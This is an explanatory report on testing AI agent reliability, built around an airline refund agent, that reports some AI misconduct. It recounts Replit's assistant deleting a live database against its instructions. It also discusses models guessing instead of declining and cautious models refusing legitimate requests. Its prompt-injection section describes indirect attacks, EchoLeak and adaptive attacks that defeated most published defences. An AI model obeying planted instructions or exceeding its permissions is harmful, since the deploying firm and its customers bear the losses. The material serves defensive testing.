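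The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But when two tokens are nearly tied, the differences can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may then change. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first different token, most pairs had almost nothing in common. Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by Morph, which sells code-editing models.

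A refund letter can say the same thing in many ways, so outputs can differ in wording but have the same result. The result can also change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the batch size and the number and type of graphics chips affect the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A rounding difference early in the chain can change the rest of it.

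Engineers can remove the variation by making every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the server down. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, the time for a task rose from 26 to 42 seconds, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) reports slowdowns of up to 36 times for matrix multiplication alone.

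Gond and colleagues propose a method with less overhead. The server generates text in the fast, variable way, then replays it in blocks of fixed size with a fixed order of additions. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that do not need repeatable answers skip the check. Fixed kernels are not sufficient by themselves. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores partial results also has to give the kernels the same input each time.

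An airline that rents its model from a provider usually controls none of this. It can set the temperature to zero, but it should expect some variation to remain. It should spread its repeated runs over busy and quiet hours and test at the temperature it will use in service. If the agent will run at a higher temperature, a test at zero would hide most of the variation customers will see.

### When a repeatable answer is wrong

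If a provider removed every source of variation from the erratic agent, each request would produce the same result every time, and the agent's consistency score would rise from 0.36 to 1. But the agent could still get about a fifth of the requests wrong. Adding a comma to a request might turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. The failures would have no visible pattern, so the airline still couldn't write a rule for which requests to send to its staff. Repeatability would help its engineers reproduce and investigate failures, which is why Gond and colleagues see most of the demand for it in testing and auditing.

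New York City's government chatbot gave illegal business advice although internal assessments had judged it capable, as Rabanser and colleagues recount from a 2024 news report. The advice looked authoritative, but a business owner who doubted it might ask again. A second answer could expose an error that came from chance, but if the error came from what the model had learned or from the documents it drew on, the second answer would repeat it and make it more convincing.

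A city's testers can use repeated runs to find out which of these problems they have, but only if they compare each answer with the law as well as with the other answers. Five matching answers to a question about employment law would get a perfect consistency score even if they were all wrong. Reporting pass^k next to the consistency score helps because a task adds to pass^k only when the answers are correct.

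### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published on 24 November 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The models answered in a single reply, without tools, so that the results would reflect the models and not the software around them.

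The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled six answers to every question. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. A model that gets one of its six answers to a question wrong has an estimated pass^4 of only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or one third, on that question.

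The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single attempts, and all five solved every family of questions at least once. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, according to Faisal. The weakest model scored 18.6%, though it solved nearly every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues measured how far each model's score fell when it had to solve a family every time instead of at least once. Across the 18 models, the drop ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

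Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster in a few families. It got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors fell at random over all the questions, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. In that respect it is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, although it got every family right at least once.

Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include pictures. These figures imply that a question with a picture produced, on average, at least 1.9 times as many errors as one without.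 The overall score is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of an agent that reads only typed refund requests, and it probably overstates the reliability of one that reads photographs of receipts.

A family score also combines consistency and robustness. A model can fail a family because it answers the same question differently on different attempts (inconsistency) or because it always fails one variant (a lack of robustness). A deployer would want separate figures for the two, because more attempts may fix the first problem but not the second.

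The questions are "easy" in the sense that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal gives the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, which is lower than that of the best models. The exam shows that the models make errors people find surprising, and the researchers chose the questions partly for that. It does not show that people would get 16 answers in a row right.

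### What the choice of questions does to the score

The researchers began with failures that people had posted on social media, sorted the skills involved into 23 types, and wrote new questions, called seeds, for each type. Each seed had to test one skill, be easy to explain and to solve without expertise, and have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. A model also had to have failed it already. In May and June 2026, the team gave each candidate seed to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. 321 seeds met every condition, and the final exam has 136 families.

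That last condition excludes every candidate question that all five models got right four times, and those may be the great majority, so the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. If only one easy question in ten had survived the selection, and the best model never failed at the other nine, its score over all easy questions would be about 99.2% instead of 92.4%. Nobody has published the real proportion, so the 92.4% cannot be converted into a failure rate for everyday use.

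Some questions that are not especially hard were also included because of chance errors. If every model gets a question wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is still 18%. Models do better on these questions when researchers test them again, which raises the scores a little.

The selection of questions may also affect the ranking. Of the five models on the panel, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A question that only OpenAI's models tend to fail had four chances to get into the exam, while one that only Google's models tend to fail had eight. OpenAI's newer models then ranked first and second. The bias may be small, because the panel's two smaller models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, probably supplied many of the errors, and newer models may not share the older models' weaknesses. Still, a narrow lead on this exam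 is weak evidence that one company's model is more reliable than another's. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, notes that scores also shift with the amount of computing a model uses for each answer.

Even so, models that can solve every family still fail some of them on some attempts. Questions that models have failed before are the most efficient way to show this, because testers would learn little from thousands of questions that no model gets wrong. Google DeepMind is collecting more of these questions through a public competition that runs until 15 December, and it keeps 432 of the current 544 private so that developers cannot train on them. An airline could use both kinds of test. It could measure the agent's failure rate on requests drawn at random from its real traffic and compare that rate with its limits. It could also keep a separate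 file of past failures and run each one many times to see whether a new version of the agent had fixed them.

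## Testing under changed conditions and under attack

Repeating a request under identical conditions shows how much an agent's results vary by chance. Conditions also vary in deployment. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, payment systems go down for a few minutes, and a software update renames a field in the booking database. Testers can measure how such changes affect an agent by introducing them deliberately, one kind at a time, and comparing the results with those of an unchanged run. Rabanser and colleagues have published procedures for three of these changes, called perturbations: rewording the request, making tools fail, and changing data formats.

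### Rewording the request

Testers first run the agent on every request as written to get a baseline success rate. They then reword each request in several ways without changing what it asks for, run the agent on the new versions, and compare the two rates. For the refund agent, "I would like a refund for my flight on 20 May, as I am too ill to travel" might become "pls refund my 20 may flight, too sick to go".

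The Princeton group had a language model write five versions of each task, then stored them so that every agent faced the same wording. The rewording has four levels. The mildest swaps synonyms and changes the tone, while stronger ones reorder the information or turn it into chat. The level used for the main results imitates real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. When a language model plays the customer, it is instructed to keep the chosen style for the whole conversation, because otherwise the wording would change only in the first message.

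It is hard to change the wording without changing the task. In one of the group's examples, a request that specified three checked bags now says the traveller will "have a few bags with me", which could just as well mean hand luggage. An agent that then books no checked bags has not really failed. Another task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version mentions both France and Paris, which the agent was supposed to work out itself. Rewording can therefore make an agent look less robust than it is by losing a detail, or more robust by adding a hint. An airline with 100 test requests and five versions of each can avoid both problems by having its staff read all 500.

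Testers should reword the agent's rules as well as the customers' requests. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade such changes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing the prohibition in different wordings and tasks would have revealed the weakness. This is a guess, because they did not run that test on Replit's assistant. An airline could easily run one on a rule such as the $500 refund limit.

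### Making tools fail

To test how an agent handles faults, engineers put a small program between the agent and its tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, the program randomly either passes the call on or returns an error. The engineers choose the error rate, rerun the whole test set and compare the result with the baseline.

Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20%. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals due to too many requests 20%, and lost connections 15%. In the remaining 10%, the tool's reply was incomplete, garbled or empty. These faults deserve more weight than their share, because an agent may mistake half a list of bookings for the whole list.

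Although the fault rate is 20%, only about 2.1% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. In the published procedure, the program gives each failed call up to three chances to recover before it returns an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). This may be one reason why most models in the Princeton study scored close to the maximum on tool faults. Anyone comparing two such tests should check in what share of calls the agent received an error.

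A refund agent also needs a test that this procedure leaves out. When the program returns an error, the call never reaches the tool, so retrying does no harm. But in real service, a payment request can time out after the money has left the account, and a retry then pays the customer twice. The airline should simulate that case and check whether the agent looks up the payment before retrying.

It should also decide what counts as a good result when a tool stays down. In the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton group used, a run succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. An agent that stops and hands over to a person therefore fails, just like one that guesses, even though the handover might be the right result under the airline's requirement.

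### Changing data formats

Testers can also change the form of the information an agent receives without changing the facts. The mildest version of the Princeton procedure only renames fields, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The medium version, which the group used, also wraps each reply in an extra layer of labels and changes the formats of dates, times and numbers, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". The severe version adds abbreviations, rearranges the structure and mixes in irrelevant text.

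The test also changes the names of the settings that the agent must fill in when it calls a tool. The test software translates the new names back before the call goes through, so the booking system stays the same. A call then fails only if the agent does not use the names it was given.

This kind of test can expose the dormant date fault described earlier, in which a model reads "03/04" as 4 March when the customer means 3 April. The fault never appears if every date in the test set is written in the form 2026-04-03. But switching to "03/04" removes information as well as changing the format, because the agent can't tell from the date alone which number is the month. The airline has to decide in advance whether the agent should infer the month from the booking or ask the customer.

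### The robustness ratio

Princeton turns each comparison into a score:

robustness = min(accuracy under perturbation / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that does equally well with and without the change scores 1, and so does one that happens to do better. The division is meant to separate robustness from capability, so that a weak agent can still get a high score if the change does not make it worse. As a result, the ratio can rank two agents in the wrong order for someone who has to choose between them:

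| Agent | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy under perturbation | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Agent B has a perfect score, yet agent A resolves more requests in both conditions. A deployer should look at the two accuracy figures and use the ratio only to find out which kinds of change lower accuracy the most.

The ratio can also hide damage. If rewording makes an agent fail at ten requests it used to handle and succeed at ten others, the ratio is still 1. That matters to the airline if the ten old failures were needless handovers and the ten new ones are wrong payments. Testers can see this by listing the requests whose result changed and checking each kind of failure against its own limit. Averaging the ratios for wording, faults and formats, as Princeton does for its overall robustness score, also hides a low score on any one of them,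 since an agent with scores of 1, 1 and 0.7 averages 0.90.

Chance has the opposite effect, because the cap reduces ratios that land above 1 by luck but leaves those below 1 unchanged. Suppose the airline runs its erratic agent, which succeeds at any request with probability 0.8, once on 100 original requests and once on 100 reworded ones. Even if the rewording makes no difference, the capped ratio will average about 0.97. A score slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence of a problem unless the testers have repeated each request many times.

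### What Claw-Eval found when tools failed

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) includes a much harsher test of tool faults. The benchmark has 300 tasks for agents that work with services such as email, calendars and company databases. The fault test ran three models on the 161 general office tasks, with three runs per task at each of four error rates: 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

At a rate of 0.6, the highest setting, each call to a service had a 60% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 35% were refusals because of too many requests, 35% were internal errors, and 30% were correct answers delayed by two to four seconds. This means that 42% of all calls returned an error. At a rate of 0.2, 14% did, nearly seven times the 2.1% in the Princeton procedure at the same nominal rate.

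The share of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three runs hardly moved. Between the lowest and highest error rates, it fell by 3.7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 1.2 points for GLM-5-Turbo, a Chinese model. The share completed in all three runs (pass^3) fell sharply:

| Model | Pass^3 with no errors | Pass^3 at an error rate of 0.6 | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
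| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 56.5% | −14.3 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 57.1% | 44.7% | −12.4 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 31.7% | −24.2 | 0.57 |

GLM-5-Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same without errors, but Gemini's score fell twice as much when errors were introduced. A deployer who saw only the results from the runs without errors would have had no reason to prefer either model. Other models tested the same way lost an average of 9.3 points on pass^3 and 3.1 points on the easier measure.

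Ye and colleagues conclude that tool errors damage consistency much more than peak capability. Part of that contrast is arithmetic. If errors reduce an agent's chance of completing a task from 90% to 80% per run, its chance of at least one success in three runs falls from 99.9% to 99.2%, while its chance of three successes falls from 73% to 51%. Almost anything that makes an agent slightly worse at tasks it usually completes will produce the same pattern, so the flat line is not evidence that the agents coped well. An airline's customer normally gets one attempt, so the relevant figure is the success rate per run, which lies between the other two.

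The scoring rule may also have added to the fall. A run passed if it scored at least 0.75, with 80% of the score for completing the task and 20% for recovering from tool errors. An agent that met no errors automatically got the full 20% and needed to complete about 69% of the task to pass, while one that met errors and recovered from none needed to complete about 94%. The rule suits the researchers' purpose because it measures recovery, but some runs may have failed even though the agent completed as much of the task as before.

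The recovery score is the share of failing tool types from which the agent eventually got a good response. Because each call failed independently, trying again was often enough. Even at the highest failure rate, 42%, four calls in a row all returned errors only about 3% of the time (0.42^4). In a real outage, which may last an hour, all four would fail, and the agent would need an alternative to retrying.

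### Problems that a second attempt does not fix

Ye and colleagues designed some tasks with a different problem. The tools worked, but the information in them was out of date, contradictory or unclear, so repeating a call returned the same misleading answer. The researchers ran 14 models three times on each task.

| Situation | Models that succeeded all three times |
|---|---|
| The request names "Manager Zhang", and the contact list has three | 3 of 14 |
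| One help article recommends software that another says the company is replacing | 2 of 14 |
| The to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as full | 0 of 14 |
| One scheduled job failed because someone had disabled another by mistake | 10 of 14 |

No model solved the calendar task even once. Nine models scored zero every time on the Zhang task because they wrote to one of the three without asking. Each row describes a single task, so these figures cannot establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that a fault test limited to timeouts and server errors leaves out harder faults. The airline could also include an old fare-rules page next to the current one, or two bookings under the same name.

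How testers grade such runs also affects the result. Ye and colleagues gave a language model the full record of each run, along with the grading code, and asked it to find problems. It missed 12 of the 27 broken safety rules and 15 of the 118 failures to handle errors that the benchmark's own grading had found. It missed the same 12 rule violations even when it was also given the services' activity logs. An ordinary program that compared each logged action with a list of forbidden ones caught them all, and human reviewers agreed with the program in all 12 cases. The airline should use such a program for rules as definite as "never pay above $500 without a supervisor".

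The three models in the fault test are now several generations old. Ye and colleagues have since tested newer models on the same office tasks, but without injected errors. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75.2% of the tasks in all three runs, 4.4 points more than the model it replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62.9% in all three, 2.7 points more than its predecessor.

### When the world moves away from the test data

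Perturbation tests cover changes that testers have thought of, but other changes happen gradually or without warning after release. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The mix of inputs may change, or the right answer to the same input may change, as when an airline rewrites its fare rules.

A change in the mix of requests can lower the success rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the refund agent succeeds at 99% of ordinary requests and 90% of those about cancelled flights. If cancellations make up 2% of requests, it succeeds 98.8% of the time. If they make up 40% during a week of storms, the rate falls to 95.4% and failures per 10,000 requests rise from 118 to 460, many of them affecting customers who will need an answer the same day.

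Many American hospitals used an alert made by the health-records company Epic to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 changed who was in hospital, the alert at the University of Michigan's hospital began giving false alarms, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the episode in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

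Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the wider effect in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of that increase was probably justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses and doctors still had to deal with the extra alerts during the pandemic, and tests on data from 2019 would not have predicted the increase.

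Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation at intervals. The airline could rerun its test each month on a fresh sample of real requests. A rise in the share of requests about cancelled flights would show up in that sample before anyone graded the answers.

### Prompt injection

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to make the agent fail, but some customers will, and they may not need any technical skill. Princeton University's response to NIST gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. A customer who is not owed the refund would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4^3) of getting it by asking three times. The response classes such inconsistency as a security weakness even where no attacker has tampered with the agent.

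Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in the text that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its owner's. It can be direct, where the attacker writes to the agent, or indirect, where the instructions are in something the agent opens while working, such as a web page, an email attachment or a database entry. The attack works because a language model receives its rules, the customer's message and any documents as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give the owner's rules priority, but this only makes a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

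Indirect injection is the greater danger for an agent that reads strangers' emails, since the victim may do nothing wrong and may not even know about the attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract a company's data without any action by a user.

### Why attackers do better than random faults

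An agent can score 1.0 on every robustness ratio and still be easy to attack. The program that injects faults picks them at random, so testers learn how the agent does on average. An attacker looks for the one input that works best and can keep trying until something succeeds. The attacker's success rate over many attempts is therefore a form of pass@k. For independent attempts, the pass@k formula gives these chances of at least one success:

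| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 emails still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Sending those emails costs almost nothing, so the airline should also watch for senders who keep trying and cut them off after a few attempts.

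Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent is completely open to attack in one situation out of 100 and immune in the rest, an attacker in a randomly chosen situation has a 1% chance of succeeding, no matter how many times they try. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows. Testers can avoid relying on the formula by making many attempts in each scenario and reporting the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

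Consistency can even help an attacker, because an input that defeats a perfectly repeatable agent once will work every time, and on every customer's account that the agent handles the same way.

### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a stored collection of known attacks against it. This helps check that a new version has not reopened an old weakness, but it usually overstates robustness. Developers have often seen the same or similar attacks while building the defence. The stored attacks are also fixed, whereas a real attacker would start by adapting to the defence.

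In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. The defences included extra wording in the model's instructions, additional training and separate filters. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence and improved according to the results, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

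These attackers had more skill, computing power and knowledge of the defences than an ordinary fraudster would, so their success rate above 90% does not predict how often attacks on the airline's inbox would succeed. But it does show that the original figures near zero were no evidence of safety against a determined attacker. Capable AI models can now carry out much of the search themselves, which is narrowing the gap between researchers and fraudsters.

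An adaptive test for the refund agent would give skilled testers a copy of the whole system, a description of its defences and a fixed budget of time or attempts. They would try to cause outcomes the airline has already listed as severe failures, such as a payment to the wrong account. An attack succeeds if the payment would have gone out. If the agent accepts a planted instruction but the payment software blocks the result, the airline should record a weakness in the agent and a success for the software.

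### Recent prompt-injection results

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. The indirect failure rate of 2.87% is almost 300 times the direct rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 24 indirect attempts for an even chance of success.

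GPT-6 Astra came out in September. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives the model the same 99.99% for direct attacks and a failure rate of 8.5% in indirect scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol's apparently better figure would show that it is more robust than both only if the tests used the same scenarios, number of attempts and definition of success.

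The number of attempts matters especially in adaptive tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed in 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack in this setting. Deployers need to know which share a supplier is reporting before they compare it with their own limit.

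Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, covers a 19-scenario benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Single attacks succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against the later Claude Mythos Preview. When attackers had 100 attempts, their success rate against Mythos Preview stayed near zero, although it would have been about 10% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success. This suggests that the model's few failures were concentrated in particular places. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further gain against indirect attacks.

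None of these figures applies directly to the refund agent, because the developers tested their models with particular tools and in particular scenarios. An airline's agent has its own instructions, sources of text and way of paying out money. The airline can reasonably use the published results to draw up a shortlist of models, but it then has to test its own system by attacking it.

### What defences cost

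An agent that refused every request would withstand every attack, so any measure of robustness against attack needs to come with a measure of how much legitimate work the agent still does with its defences on.

Models trained to be more cautious tend to refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in security-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also turned down more legitimate ones. Separate filters, known as classifiers, have the same problem. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the filters on those models raised fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 at its launch, and work to reduce them further was continuing. Both examples concern deliberate misuse rather than instructions hidden in documents, but a filter for prompt injection faces the same trade-off.

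The trade-off is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the airline's 10,000 monthly requests contain an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly stopping 1% of genuine requests. It stops nine attacks and about 100 genuine requests. If each of those genuine requests goes to a member of staff, the filter alone uses up two-thirds of the 150 needless handovers and late answers that the airline allows. One attack still gets through, and more may get through once attackers adapt to the filter. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also stop more genuine requests.

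Some defences also make an agent less useful. The airline could tell its agent to ignore every instruction in an attachment, but a customer may attach a letter from a travel agent that explains how to divide a refund between two passengers. The agent has to use the letter as information about what the customer wants without treating it as authority to pay. It is safer to let the agent read the letter and rely on the separate program that checks payments, since a limit on permissions still holds when the model has been deceived. But every legitimate refund outside the limit then has to wait for a person.

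## Finding out whether failures can be foreseen

An agent that fails at 2% of refund requests may still be good enough if the airline can tell in advance which 2% and send those to its staff. The forecast could come from the agent, if it reports how confident it is, from a separate program that has learned from the agent's test results to estimate the chance of success on each request, or from staff who judge which requests the agent will get wrong. Testers can check all three kinds of forecast in the same way, by recording the forecast before anyone grades the result and then comparing the two.

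### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests and get 80 right. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 95% confidence on 80 requests and gets 76 of them right. It reports 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 4 right.

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. In Princeton's version, testers sort the forecasts into ten bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). They find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks. Both agents have an error of zero, because every confidence level they report matches their success rate at that level.

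The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Agent A scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Agent B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,216 of them (76 × 16), the failure does in 16, and 368 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,216 + 184) / 1,600, or 0.875.

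The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Agent A's 80 successes contribute 0.2² each and its 20 failures 0.8² each, for an average of 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.07 for agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
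| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier error | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Error rate on the rest after staff take the 20 least certain requests | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most to the airline. If staff handle agent B's 20 doubtful requests, only 4 errors remain among the other 80. With agent A, as with the erratic agent, the airline can only pick requests for staff to handle at random.

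Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. An agent could get the same results as B but report 99% where B reports 95%, and 60% where B reports 20%. Its calibration error would be 0.11, but its AUROC would still be 0.875. After one round of tests, the airline would know to read this agent's "60%" as 20%. No such correction would help with agent A, because it always reports the same confidence.

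The Brier score can mislead testers who compare agents with different success rates. An agent that is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence has a Brier error of about 0.02. Princeton's overall predictability score is 1 minus this error, so this agent would get 0.98 and agent B would get 0.93, even though the first agent never warns of a failure and B warns of most of its failures. Princeton also publishes calibration and AUROC separately, and a deployer who wants to hand over doubtful cases should look at the AUROC first.

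### Setting a confidence threshold

To use the forecasts, the airline needs a confidence threshold. The agent acts if its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise hands the request to staff. The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose a handover costs $5 in staff time and a mistake by the agent costs $200 on average. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, letting it act has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $200, which is less than $5 only when *p* is above 97.5%. If staff also get 1% of these requests wrong, the expected cost of a handover rises to $7 and the threshold falls to 96.5%.

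By that standard the airline should not let agent B act alone on anything, since even its confident answers are right only 95% of the time. A lower threshold would not meet the airline's written limits either. At 10,000 requests a month, a threshold of 50% would send 2,000 to staff. The agent would have got 400 of those right, and the airline allows only 150 needless handovers and late answers. The agent would also fail on 400 of the requests it kept. Good discrimination makes a moderately accurate agent more useful, but doesn't always make the agent good enough to use.

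The airline should choose the threshold on one set of requests and measure the error rate on another, because a threshold that looks best on the first set does so partly by luck. It may also want different thresholds for different actions, since a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong payment.

### Getting a confidence figure out of a language model

A language model's probabilities for the next token don't show how likely its answer is to be true, so testers have to find this out indirectly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares three ways of doing so. The simplest is to ask the model, after it has answered, how likely it is to be right. The second is to show the answer to the same model in a fresh conversation, ask whether it is correct or incorrect, and read off the probability the model assigns to each option. The third is to ask the model, before it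 answers, whether it knows the answer.

Testers can also ask the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. This helps detect random errors but not errors that repeat, such as the steady agent's mistakes with group bookings.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside the network whether the model will succeed, before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that such probes predicted a model's failures on maths problems better than the problems' difficulty for people did. The length of the model's reasoning was a poor substitute for a probe, since GPT-OSS, an open model, wrote more on problems that people find hard even when it could solve them easily. An airline that rents a closed model usually can't use a probe, because the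 provider doesn't expose those numbers.

### Why models guess instead of declining

A model could give the plainest warning of a failure by saying that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in a hard exam. Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), sets out the argument in two stages, starting with initial training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some errors are unavoidable at this stage even if the training text contains no mistakes, because the text gives the model little basis for learning one-off details such as an obscure person's birthday. Rules that recur constantly, such as those of grammar, don't have this problem.

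Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, and 77.5 on average if it guesses. Developers who choose models by that score will end up with models that guess.

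Kalai and colleagues propose stating a different scoring rule in the question itself. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining earns *t*, a number between 0 and 1. To get the best score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the model in the example would score 92.5 by declining the 30 questions it can only guess at, and still 77.5 by guessing. Declining everything would earn 75.

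In their own test, four frontier models declined to answer more often as *t* rose, but when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by declining every question. Moon's results from November 2026 are less encouraging. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions, and at 0.75 all 12 also scored less than they would have by always declining. They declined 20% of the questions on average, which rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain".

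This apparent caution was a response to the wording, not the threshold. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of questions the models declined by less than one percentage point. Without the line, they declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold. Some would decline a question when the rule required 50% confidence but answer it when the rule required 90%. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, and the threshold still made almost no difference.

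These were small models, and the frontier models did move in the right direction. The experiment tests whether existing models follow a rule in the prompt, so it doesn't refute the claim that scoring causes guessing. That argument is about what would happen if developers trained and selected models under such a rule. Moon tried some training of this kind on one 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed the test he had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on.

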